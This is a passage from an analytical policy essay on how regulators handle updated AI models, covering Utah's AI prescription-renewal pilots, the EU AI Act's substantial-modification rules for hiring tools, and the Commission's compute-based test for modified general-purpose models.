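The office has since tightened the first step. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Previously, a run of good decisions about blood pressure pills could also have ended the advance checks on antidepressants. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which controls heart rhythm. Another company, Legion Health, has a much narrower permission, for only maintenance drugs for psychiatric conditions, according to the Utah Office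 of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

In October 2026 the state added three pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. Nolla's service began the same month. Its system's task is harder than Doctronic's because it must diagnose acne and choose a treatment. It may prescribe only creams and other topical medicines, and must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases.

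*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The office describes a stricter first stage, in which two physicians must approve every prescription. A company can apply to move on only when physicians have agreed with at least 95% of the system's decisions and the system has missed none of its mandatory stops across hundreds of cases. The office describes the final stage as a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases.

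### Early results and the medical board's objections

Doctronic supported its application with a study, co-authored by its chief executive, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These results are encouraging but are weak evidence about renewals, where the skill is noticing when a familiar prescription no longer suits the patient.

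About three months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. According to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and physicians' disagreements with the system involved at most minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Because a clinician had authorised every renewal, the safety record reflects the system and its supervisors together, as Tesla's record in the Netherlands does.

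In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office calling for the pilot's immediate suspension and arguing that the state should have involved the board's members earlier, according to News From The States. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* quotes the board's medical argument that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The state replied the next day and kept the pilot going. The board now has a working group that comments on new proposals.

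The board is right that this kind of harm is easy to miss, because a patient who stays on a second-best drug rarely has an incident to report. But physicians also renew prescriptions without seeing the patient, so the AI should be compared with what they actually do. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI and how often human reviewers disagree with each other. If two physicians disagree on 6% of renewals, an AI that disagrees with them at the same rate may be no worse than another physician.

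### When the company changes the model

Doctronic's contract covers the company's "artificial intelligence technology". In 2024 the Utah Legislature defined that term as a computer system, application or other product that uses AI, so the contract seems to still cover the product after the company retrains or replaces the model inside it. Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the contract, includes feeding clinical outcomes back into training and regularly updating the system's guidelines and safety limits.

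Changes to Doctronic's proposal need written approval. Nolla's main terms, set out in the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), similarly require every party to sign an amendment. But Doctronic's proposal describes the steps the system follows without naming a model or version, so a new model that followed the same steps might not need an amendment.

A new model would not restart the supervision either. The 250 prescriptions count towards a medication group whichever version handled them, so a company could earn lighter checks with one model and then switch to another. The office has ways to restore the checks, but they depend on someone first noticing a decline or an injury. Its *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* asks applicants how they would return to an earlier phase if performance got worse. In the pilots that diagnose and treat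 patients, a critical failure or severe adverse event sends the system back to full physician review.

The state could instead send every new version back to the first phase. For a company that updates its model twice a year, this would be a reasonable condition for letting the system prescribe on its own. A company that updates weekly would never leave the first phase unless it updated less often.

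### Proposals for a real licence

Some proposals go further than temporary relief. Slides from the State of Utah list physician licensure among several possible models for clinical AI. This model would combine training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and continuing enforcement by the licensing agency. In an article on software as a medical practitioner, Bressman and colleagues similarly argue that device rules suit software with a narrow function, but that systems doing much of a clinician's job need something closer to a clinician's licence, with a defined scope of practice and continuing oversight.

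The Cicero Institute, a think tank, has drafted a similar state law. Its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) treats clinical AI as the practice of medicine, which states already regulate. It argues that developers must now choose between waiting years for federal device approval and releasing unregulated consumer apps, and that insurers have no way to pay for the work of an unlicensed AI.

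In Congress, Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The system would need authorisation under state law to prescribe the drug in question, and approval, clearance or authorisation from the FDA. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, an analysis by the law firm Quarles, notes that the bill could displace state programmes like Utah's.

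Cummings, an engineer who studies autonomous vehicles, has made a similar proposal outside medicine, which is to adapt the examinations that test human drivers and pilots on practical skill and knowledge of the rules. Cummings puts particular weight on an autonomous system's ability to cope with uncertainty, which examiners largely take for granted in people.

### Is the system a practitioner or a device?

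Utah's agreements relax only state law. Under federal law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Congress made an exception for software that supports health professionals, as long as they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support limits this exception to software for professionals, so a tool that advises patients directly can still be a device.

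On that reading, the exception is hard to apply to a system that prescribes before any physician has looked at the case. Its maker could argue that renewing a prescription is the practice of medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. The office says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority over devices, and Doctronic's contract makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. Neither settles whether the company needs permission.

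If these systems are devices that need FDA review, their makers must either submit significant changes to the agency or agree a change plan with it. That would provide a check on new models, which Doctronic's contract lacks. H.R. 238 would have the same effect, because it requires FDA authorisation as well as a state's permission.

### Why a short examination can license a person

A medical licensing examination takes a few days and covers a tiny part of what a doctor will see in forty years. States rely on it anyway, partly because the person who passes it is the person who then treats patients. Doctors forget things and pick up bad habits, but gradually enough for colleagues to have time to notice. But a company can replace its AI model overnight without changing the name or screen that patients see.

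Copying is a separate problem because a model repeats the mistakes from a blind spot wherever the company uses it, while a doctor's blind spot harms only that doctor's patients. Copying also has an advantage, since a test of one copy is good evidence about every other copy with the same settings, whereas an examiner can't assess other doctors by testing one.

Examiners can also test only a small part of medicine because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain how to manage asthma and heart failure has very probably learned to check for allergies too. This inference is much less safe with AI, because a model can answer difficult questions and still fail at something a trainee finds easy. Utah's decision to require a separate track record for each medication group is a sensible response, though performance may also vary within a group. A system might handle blood pressure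 pills well except when the patient also has kidney disease.

The examination is also only the last of many checks on a doctor. Teachers and senior colleagues watch the candidate for years, and they can hold back someone who is careless or dishonest even if they do well in examinations. No outsider watches a company train its model in this way. Utah's staged supervision partly makes up for this by having physicians observe the finished system at work.

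Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" under such staged designs. Doctors also work without a supervisor once they finish training, but a newly independent doctor is the same person the supervisors observed. An AI system may by then be running on a model that its supervisors never saw.

Finally, a licensing board can discipline a doctor, who has an income and a reputation to lose. A model has neither, so any deterrent has to work on the people responsible for it. The office stresses that every prescription is issued under a human physician's licence, that companies must carry insurance or insure themselves, and that patients can still sue. It also maintains that the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. But in Doctronic's contract, the licensing agency agrees not to enforce several rules, including those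 on unprofessional conduct, against a clinician whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. For those renewals, the threat of professional discipline largely disappears, and the remaining deterrent is the company's fear of lawsuits and of losing the agreement.

By ending an agreement, the state can remove the company's protection for every copy of an AI system at once, a power that no board has over doctors.

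### Longer examinations and constant observation

Supporters of licensing can answer much of this by pointing out that an AI can work through 10,000 cases overnight and do so again after each update. A 300-question examination would have only about 30 questions on the group that the test update harms, which is too few to reveal the decline, but 10,000 cases would be enough.

Long examinations also help with uneven ability, because examiners can include hundreds of cases on each drug and each kind of patient instead of assuming that a system good at one is good at another. Examiners still have to choose the right groups and, as with driverless cars and diagnostic tools, keep finding new cases. Written cases that supply all the facts also don't test whether the system would have found them out from a patient, who may forget to mention a drug or misunderstand a question.

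Whoever deploys an AI can also monitor every case it handles, which would be intolerable and expensive with a doctor. Doctronic's contract requires a log of every decision point, and a second AI model reviews every conversation. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician. But the second model may miss the same things as the first, and a pharmacist has less of the patient's history than the system does. Physicians could check everything, but then the service would save them much less time.

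These replies make a good case for licensing an AI based on repeated examinations, but not for letting a single pass cover later versions. Each new version would have to sit the examination before it treated anyone. The licence would set a standard that stays the same across versions, as the careful driver standard does for cars, but each examination result would be evidence only about the version tested.

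### The test update at the pharmacy

Suppose the test update is a retrained model for renewing prescriptions, and the affected group is patients with kidney disease, who often need different doses. An error is a renewal decision that a careful physician would reject. If the reviewers reject every error and nothing else, they agree with the old version in 92% of cases and the new one in 93%. Neither reaches the 95% that the office describes for Nolla, so under those terms both versions would stay in the first stage, where physicians can correct mistakes before patients take the drug.

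Doctronic's contract sets no such figure, so suppose that the old version has already reached the final phase under it. The company then installs the new version without asking the state. If the service handles 2,000 renewals a month, 200 of them for patients with kidney disease, reviewers could expect to find this many errors in that group:

| What physicians review | Cases in the group | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
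|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% sample for a month | 20 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| A 10% sample for a year | 240 | 19 | 26 |
| Every case for a month | 200 | 16 | 22 |
| Every case for a year | 2,400 | 192 | 264 |

Only a full year of complete review clearly distinguishes the two versions, and only if the company counts kidney patients separately. The monthly reports to the office would probably show slightly better agreement with physicians. Utah's rule about medication groups would not help much either, because patients with kidney disease take drugs from most of the groups.

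Testing the new version before release would work better. The company could run both versions on 10,000 stored cases for which physicians had already determined the right answer, and would find that the new version made 30 more errors among the 1,000 kidney patients. It could then have the system refer all kidney patients to a physician, as the system already must with complicated cases, and use the new version for everyone else.

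If the company released the update to everyone and a kidney patient was harmed, the patient could sue. The state could end the agreement, but that would also take the service away from the other nine in ten patients, for whom the new version makes fewer mistakes.

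## A hiring tool under the EU AI Act

Unlike Doctronic's contract with Utah, the EU's AI Act has a rule for a change of model. The rule applies in many fields, including software that ranks job applicants. The maker of a hiring tool must assess the tool before sale and again after any substantial modification. The maker carries out both assessments itself, so its freedom to update the tool depends largely on what it wrote in the first one.

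### Who assesses the tool

The Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. They cover risk management, training data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These requirements will apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

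According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, makers of hiring tools must use internal control, a conformity assessment without a notified body. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* describes three checks. The maker verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, and examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies. It also verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation.

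Certification normally requires an independent party, and internal control has none. It is closer to the way American carmakers certify their own cars.

Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition software, can choose internal control only if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, this body audits the maker's quality system, examines the documentation and runs its own tests if it finds the maker's tests inadequate. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model. As with the highest-risk medical devices, the notified body decides whether a later change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

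The maker of a hiring tool decides alone whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, under a procedure called internal control. The Commission can move hiring tools to the notified body procedure by a delegated act, without a full new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough staff and resources. How well internal control prevents harm will be hard to judge for some years, because no hiring tool has yet had to go through that procedure.

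### The baseline in the documentation

To decide whether a change is substantial, a maker has to compare the new version with the one described in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what that documentation must contain.

The documentation must state the tool's intended purpose, its version, and how that version relates to earlier ones. It must give the tool's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy "for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the maker intends it to be used. The maker must also describe how it measured accuracy and possible discrimination, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. If the maker has determined changes to the tool in advance, point 2(f) requires a detailed description of those changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the tool compliant, and the test reports must cover the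 changes too.

For a simple hiring tool, the entries might state that version 3.0 ranks applicants for entry-level retail jobs, makes errors in 8% of cases, and will be retrained each year on recent applications. The version number identifies an artifact, and the error rate describes a competence. The retraining entry is a change plan, like those the FDA reviews for medical devices.

The list does not require a breakdown by age, sex or disability, so the maker has some discretion over which groups to report. If the maker reports accuracy for men and women but not for disabled applicants, a later decline in accuracy for disabled applicants will not show up against the baseline.

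Annex IV also requires a description of relevant changes over the tool's lifetime. If the maker had kept the file properly, an authority investigating a complaint in 2030 could use this description to work out which version rejected an applicant and what the maker knew about that version.

### When a change needs a new assessment

Article 3(23) of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 3*, defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system goes on the market or into service that is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the maker assessed the system.

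A change that the maker foresaw is therefore not a substantial modification, however large it is. An unforeseen change with neither effect, such as a new button colour, is not one either. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for any substantial modification, even if only the current customer will use the modified system.

The word "affects" is hard to interpret. On a narrow reading, a change affects compliance only if the system no longer meets a requirement. The maker could then retrain its hiring tool without a new assessment as long as it believed the tool still complied. But the purpose of an assessment is to find out whether the tool complies, so the maker would have to answer that question before deciding whether to do an assessment.

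Recital 128 of the AI Act supports a broader reading. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they cannot override its articles. This one refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Neither example necessarily makes a system unlawful, so the recital suggests that reasonable doubt about compliance is enough.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) also takes a broad view of which changes affect compliance. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The paper includes changes that make a system meet its requirements to a different degree, such as retraining that alters accuracy across subgroups. If any difference in degree counted, nearly every retraining would affect compliance, since retraining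 rarely leaves accuracy unchanged for every subgroup. Schnurr therefore proposes that a change should count when it significantly affects performance or qualities such as bias and robustness. This is a sensible compromise, but makers still need to know how large an effect must be to count as significant.

### Does planned retraining count as learning?

Article 43(4) has a rule for systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the maker determined them at the first assessment and described them under point 2(f) of Annex IV.

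This clearly covers a tool that adjusts itself each time a recruiter accepts or rejects its suggestions. It less clearly covers a tool whose maker collects a year of applications, retrains the model in-house and sends customers a new version. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A model that stays fixed for a year and then gets new weights from its developers does not adapt automatically in the ordinary sense. But a maker that has fully automated its retraining could argue that its system does, and it would then be hard to draw a line between yearly and nightly updates.

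The special rule is probably best read as not covering periodic retraining by the maker. But for every system, the definition in Article 3(23) already excludes changes that the first assessment foresaw or planned. A maker that planned its yearly retraining can therefore rely on this exclusion whether or not the tool "learns".

The two routes may have different conditions. The special rule requires the maker to determine the changes to both the system and its performance, and to describe them in detail. The general definition only requires the first assessment to have foreseen or planned the change. If a court read this difference literally, a company that retrains by hand could comply with a vaguer plan than a company whose product learns automatically. It is hard to see why lawmakers would have wanted that. Point 2(f) is not limited to learning systems, so a careful maker would describe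 planned retraining under it in either case.

Schnurr notes that even with a plan, performance changes must stay within the bounds of the original risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create new risks. If a maker plans to retrain its tool and predicts that accuracy will stay the same or improve for all groups, it has foreseen the retraining but not a version that is much worse for one of those groups.

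### The older test for ordinary products

The idea of substantial modification is older than AI regulation. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a non-binding guide to EU product rules, explains when a modified product counts as a new one. Schnurr identifies three criteria in the 2022 edition. First, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment. Second, it must change the nature of the hazard or increase the level of risk. Third, someone must make the modified product available or put it into service.

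Suppose a workshop fits a woodcutting saw with a motor that runs twice as fast as the old one. If the original risk assessment did not cover that speed and the faster blade is more dangerous, the saw is a new product once the workshop sells it or starts using it. The saw would not become a new product if the workshop fitted a quieter motor that ran at the same speed as the old one.

The *Blue Guide*'s test is whether a change increases risk, while the AI Act's is whether it affects compliance. If retraining made a hiring tool more accurate for every group, it would not increase the risk, so the tool would not be a new product under the *Blue Guide*. Under the AI Act, a strict reader could still argue that the change affects compliance, because the accuracy figures in the documentation would no longer be correct. Treating improvements as substantial modifications would discourage them, so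 the *Blue Guide*'s test is better here.

The *Blue Guide* also lets the maker reuse test results and documents in a new assessment if they cover aspects that the modification does not affect. After retraining a hiring tool, the maker could keep the instructions for human oversight and the description of the user interface. It would have to repeat the tests of accuracy, robustness and bias, since retraining can change any of these. A careful maker would run those tests before releasing the new version anyway, so the legal procedure should add little for such a maker apart from paperwork.

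Under the guide, a software update counts as maintenance if it does not affect compliance, which is harder to show for a retrained model than for a few changed lines of code.

### Changes to one recruitment tool

Schnurr illustrates the problem with the example of a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed it for ranking candidates against a profile for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's HR department then reconfigures it to assess current employees for promotion as well, and adds performance reviews, attendance records and a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Assessing employees for promotion is a separate high-risk use, and nobody tested the tool on the new data. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. The video feature could also be illegal if it infers emotions, because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces.

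Four variants are harder:

| Change | Who makes it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks applicants for all jobs at the company | Retailer | Whether a wider group of jobs is a new purpose |
| The model is retrained on the last twelve months of applications | Retailer | Whether small shifts between groups affect compliance |
| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer, with the vendor's own settings | Whether the vendor assessed these settings |
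| A newer general-purpose model inside the tool | Vendor | Whether the first assessment covered a new model |

The first variant adds no functions or data. Schnurr considers it ambiguous because the Act's list of high-risk uses puts recruitment for all jobs in the same category. But the definition in Article 3(23) refers to the purpose for which the tool was assessed, which here was ranking people for entry-level retail jobs. The vendor's accuracy figures also come from those jobs, so they are poor evidence of how well the tool ranks accountants. Both the definition's wording and the evidence favour a new assessment.

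Retraining a hiring tool on recent applications can teach the new version the old version's mistakes. An employer learns how well the people it hired do their jobs, but almost nothing about the people it rejected. If the old version ranked some good applicants too low, recruiters probably did not interview them, and the new training data may record them as unsuitable. The maker therefore needs a test set in which people have judged the applicants without seeing the tool's ranking.

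Changing the scoring weights can have large effects even if the model, code and training data stay the same. Suppose the tool combines a skills score with a score for continuous employment. One applicant has 90 for skills and 40 for continuity, after two years spent caring for a parent. Another has 70 for skills and 90 for continuity. If skills count for 80% of the total, the first applicant wins by 80 to 74. If the two scores count equally, the second wins by 80 to 65. People with career gaps do much worse under equal weighting. Lowering the cut-off has a milder effect, since it puts more people on the shortlist.

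The vendor supplied these settings, so it can argue that it foresaw their use. That argument is convincing only if the vendor tested the range of settings that customers can choose. If it tested only the default weights, it should either test more settings or offer fewer.

In the fourth variant, the new general-purpose model significantly affects the tool's accuracy. The vendor might have planned for newer models in general terms, but it could hardly have described in detail a model that did not exist yet. It could, however, have specified the tests any replacement must pass.

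A customer that substantially modifies the tool becomes the provider of the modified version, with the legal duties of a maker. The retailer's HR department could then have to organise a conformity assessment that it lacks the staff and test data to carry out. Under the 2026 amendment, the original vendor must give the new provider sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and access for testing. Authorities can fine a vendor that refuses. But Schnurr finds no clear duty for the retailer to tell the vendor about the modification, so the vendor may not find out.

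Vendors often send a small share of users to a new version and compare the results with the current one. If the new version ranks real applicants, the trial could count as testing in real-world conditions or as use of a modified product. The Act allows such testing for high-risk systems only under conditions that include a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. Simply switching 5% of applicants to a new model would meet none of these conditions.

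### The advantage of a broad first assessment

Because a foreseen change needs no new assessment, vendors have an incentive to foresee as much as possible. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice. A vendor that assesses its tool only for entry-level retail jobs has less to test at first, but its customers may later have to pay for their own assessments. Assessing the tool for all jobs and several kinds of retraining takes more work at the start but gives customers more freedom.

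A broad assessment is good for applicants if evidence supports all of it. A vendor that claims its tool can rank candidates for any job should have tested it on nurses, drivers and managers, and should have to document its accuracy for each. The danger is that claiming breadth is much easier than testing for it. The FDA reviews change plans before a product goes on sale, but under internal control nobody outside the vendor does. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules, may find that the description was not detailed enough only years later, when the tool may already have ranked millions of people.

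Many small updates can also have a large combined effect. Suppose a maker's plan allows each new version's error rate for any group to be up to one percentage point higher than the previous version's, and the maker retrains every three months. A group's error rate could rise from 8% to 16% in two years without any update violating the plan.

Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether minor updates have added up to a substantial modification. For devices, the FDA recommends comparing each version with the original. In this example, a check that did the same and allowed a decline of two points would stop the third update, at 11%.

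This check would fill a gap, but Schnurr presents it as an optional safeguard for a permissive approach in which routine updates generally need no new assessment. The paper also warns about the cost to companies. A maker that keeps its original test set could keep much of that cost low by running the latest version on the same cases and some new ones. It matters more who does the checking, because a maker that checks its own updates can choose the groups and the margin to suit the result, as it can in the first assessment.

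### Guidance from cybersecurity law

The Commission has already had to explain substantial modification in another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products and defines the term in much the same way as the AI Act. The Commission published its guidance on 27 July 2026. According to *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the guidance includes 67 practical examples and is not binding. The Cyber Resilience Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for hiring tools.

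Schnurr describes the method in an earlier draft. The maker considers whether an update brings new or increased risks not anticipated in the original risk assessment. The factors include new routes for an attacker, new kinds of attack, and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks. For example, an update that adds remote login to a device might open a new route, while one that corrects a spelling mistake in a menu would not.

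Software engineers can often find a new route by reading the code, but a retrained hiring tool usually has no new functions to find, so the first two factors are of little use. The third is a good fit because unfair rejection is a known risk that retraining can make more likely. If the Commission used this factor for AI systems, a rise in errors for one group could make an update substantial even if the tool did nothing new. But makers would have to measure the likelihood of unfair rejection before and after each update, and the Commission would have to decide how large a rise counts as substantial.

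The Commission's list of planned documents, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes equivalent guidance under the AI Act on substantial modification. In May 2026 the Commission published a draft on which systems are high-risk, more than three months late. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) noted that guidance on companies' obligations would follow. By early December the Commission appeared not to have published the guidelines on substantial modification.

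Schnurr wants them to combine general criteria with examples of changes that are and are not substantial, and a list of the places where changes occur, such as the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the arrangements for human oversight. Schnurr also supports numerical thresholds where feasible, as long as they do not favour one technology over another. For retraining, a threshold for each affected group would probably help makers more than another general criterion.

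### Tools already on the market

The requirements for hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as many medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the definition of substantial modification or the rule on pre-determined changes.

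It also clarified the rules for systems already on sale. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling units of the same "type and model" without meeting the new requirements, until the design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A private employer's tool has no such final date, so the maker's obligations depend largely on whether retraining changes the design. Retraining may change the weights completely while the architecture, inputs and purpose stay the same. A maker could argue that the design is intact and keep retraining the tool for years without a conformity assessment. Recital 39 of the amendment is inconsistent about how much change matters. One sentence lets sales continue as long as the design "remains unchanged", while another requires full compliance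 only after a significant change.

A hiring tool released before the deadline has no first assessment to compare later versions with, so the maker has no plan for updates to cite and an authority has no declared accuracy figures to use. This gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and describe later updates as minor. The Commission could reduce the problem by treating retraining as a significant design change when it clearly alters how the tool treats particular groups, though an authority would still need test results for the old version to prove the difference.

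### The test update in recruitment

Suppose the test update is a retrained version of a hiring tool that its maker has assessed under the Act. An error is a decision to shortlist or reject someone that experienced recruiters would reverse. The affected group is applicants with a disability, some of whom have gaps in their work history. After the update, the error rate is 11% for them and about 6.6% for everyone else, so a disabled applicant is about 1.7 times as likely to get the wrong decision.

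Whether the maker needs a new assessment depends on what the first one contained:

| Plan in the first assessment | Is the update a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| No mention of retraining | Probably, because the tool has become less accurate for one group |
| Yearly retraining, with no limits on performance | Unclear; the maker can argue that it foresaw the change |
| Yearly retraining, with overall errors of at most 10% | Probably not, because the overall rate is 7% |
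| Yearly retraining, with errors of at most 10% in each group, including disabled applicants | Probably, because one group's rate is 11% |

The maker that set itself the strictest limits most clearly has to do a new assessment, while a maker with vague limits can release the same update without one and have a reasonable legal defence. Detailed guidance on point 2(f) could correct this by requiring every retraining plan to include limits for the groups most at risk.

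Even a new assessment may not stop the update, because the company would assess its own tool and the Act sets no maximum error rate for hiring tools. The company might conclude that 11% is acceptable, enter the new figure in the documentation and release the update. An authority that later read the file would at least see who had signed the test report and that the company knew of the gap.

Finding the gap is harder in recruitment than in medicine. A patient's record usually shows their age, but few applicants disclose a disability, and EU data protection law restricts the use of health data. The 2026 amendment lets makers process such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. A maker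 could therefore recruit disabled volunteers for a test set, though it would need a great many.

The maker of a diagnostic tool could keep the old version just for patients over eighty, but keeping it just for disabled applicants would be impractical. The hiring tool would need data on who was disabled, and sorting applicants that way could itself be discriminatory. Its maker could keep the old version for everyone, which would mean more errors overall, or look for the cause of the problem. If the new model had learned to penalise gaps in employment, the maker could correct the training data and test again before sending the update to employers.

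## General-purpose models under approved products

The vendor of a hiring tool can decide when to retrain it, but if the tool is built on a general-purpose model, the model's supplier decides when to retrain the most important part of the product. The supplier doesn't risk losing a product approval, because neither the EU nor California requires one for the model itself. Both rely mainly on documents that developers write about their models and keep up to date.

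### No intended purpose and no first assessment

Regulators of cars, medical devices and hiring tools judge a change by comparing it with something they or the maker assessed earlier. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems lack this reference point because no initial conformity assessment has defined their intended purpose. The AI Act's test for substantial modification therefore does not work the same way for them.

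When a company builds a CV filter on a general-purpose system, the purpose is clear, and the company takes on a maker's duties for a high-risk system. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a general assistant becomes a high-risk system if a company gives it to all employees and some HR staff use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. A university faces the same uncertainty if lecturers use an assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then mark students' work by hand against those answers. An assistant whose supplier lets it plan and use tools by itself may start doing high-risk work that nobody deliberately gave it.

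If the assistant later gets worse at comparing candidates, there may be no earlier error rate to measure the change against, because its supplier may never have tested that ability. An authority could test every version on the same set of tasks, but it would have to select those tasks from thousands of uses.

### When a changed model is still the same model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mostly avoid this problem by relying on how developers made a model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

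In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first stage of training, which gives it general abilities, and includes anything its provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date throughout. If the model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing that risk.

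The Commission chose this broad approach because developers often merge models, compress them or train one to imitate another, which makes it hard to say what counts as a separate model. Under this approach, two versions can count as the same model even if they behave very differently, and a new pre-training run creates a new model even if the result is almost identical to the old one. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) objects that the guidelines never clearly define a model, so it is unclear who is responsible for some modified versions.

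A provider's own updates can still increase its duties. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concluded that fine-tuning probably counts towards this total, and the Commission's guidelines confirm this. A provider that uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁴ for later training has therefore used 1.1 × 10²⁵. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

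### The one-third test

When a company modifies another company's model, the Commission considers it the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

Suppose a supplier trained a model with 50 billion parameters (weights) on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Commission accepts a common approximation for the computation, six times the parameters times the tokens:

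6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The threshold for a modifier is a third of this, or 10²⁴ operations. To cross it, a company would have to train the model on more than 3.3 trillion additional tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about one 33,000th of the threshold.

Suppliers often keep the original model's training compute secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of a legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for other models. The Commission generally treats a model that produces language as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ operations.

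| Original model | Line if the modifier knows the original figure | Line if it cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁴ operations, no systemic risk | 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 10²⁶ operations, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

A company that uses 10²³ operations to modify the first model is well below the line if it knows the original figure, but at about three times the line if it does not, so modifiers have a good reason to ask their suppliers for the figure. That figure may still be imprecise, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. If the supplier's 3 × 10²⁴ is such an estimate, the true line could be anywhere from 0.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁴.

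A modifier that becomes a provider usually only has to document its own changes and the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk in the new version and notify the European Commission. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The same training run can therefore have different legal results depending on who performs it. A start-up that further trains the 3 × 10²⁴ model with 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations becomes the provider of a modified model, with duties of its own. If the original supplier does the same training, the Commission still treats the result as the same model. The test helps decide who is responsible for a version, but it does not show whether that version can still do what the previous one did.

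### Why the Commission counts computation

Computation is fairly easy to estimate, and it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission sets the limit as a fraction of the computation used to train the original model because fine-tuning a large model on a given set of examples takes more computation than fine-tuning a small one. With a fixed limit, the same fine-tuning could make someone the provider of a large model but not of a small one.

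But small changes can matter a great deal. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that a compute threshold would not catch a small amount of fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. A company could also keep its training just below the threshold. Giving a model new tools or a new system prompt requires no training, so such changes score zero on the test.

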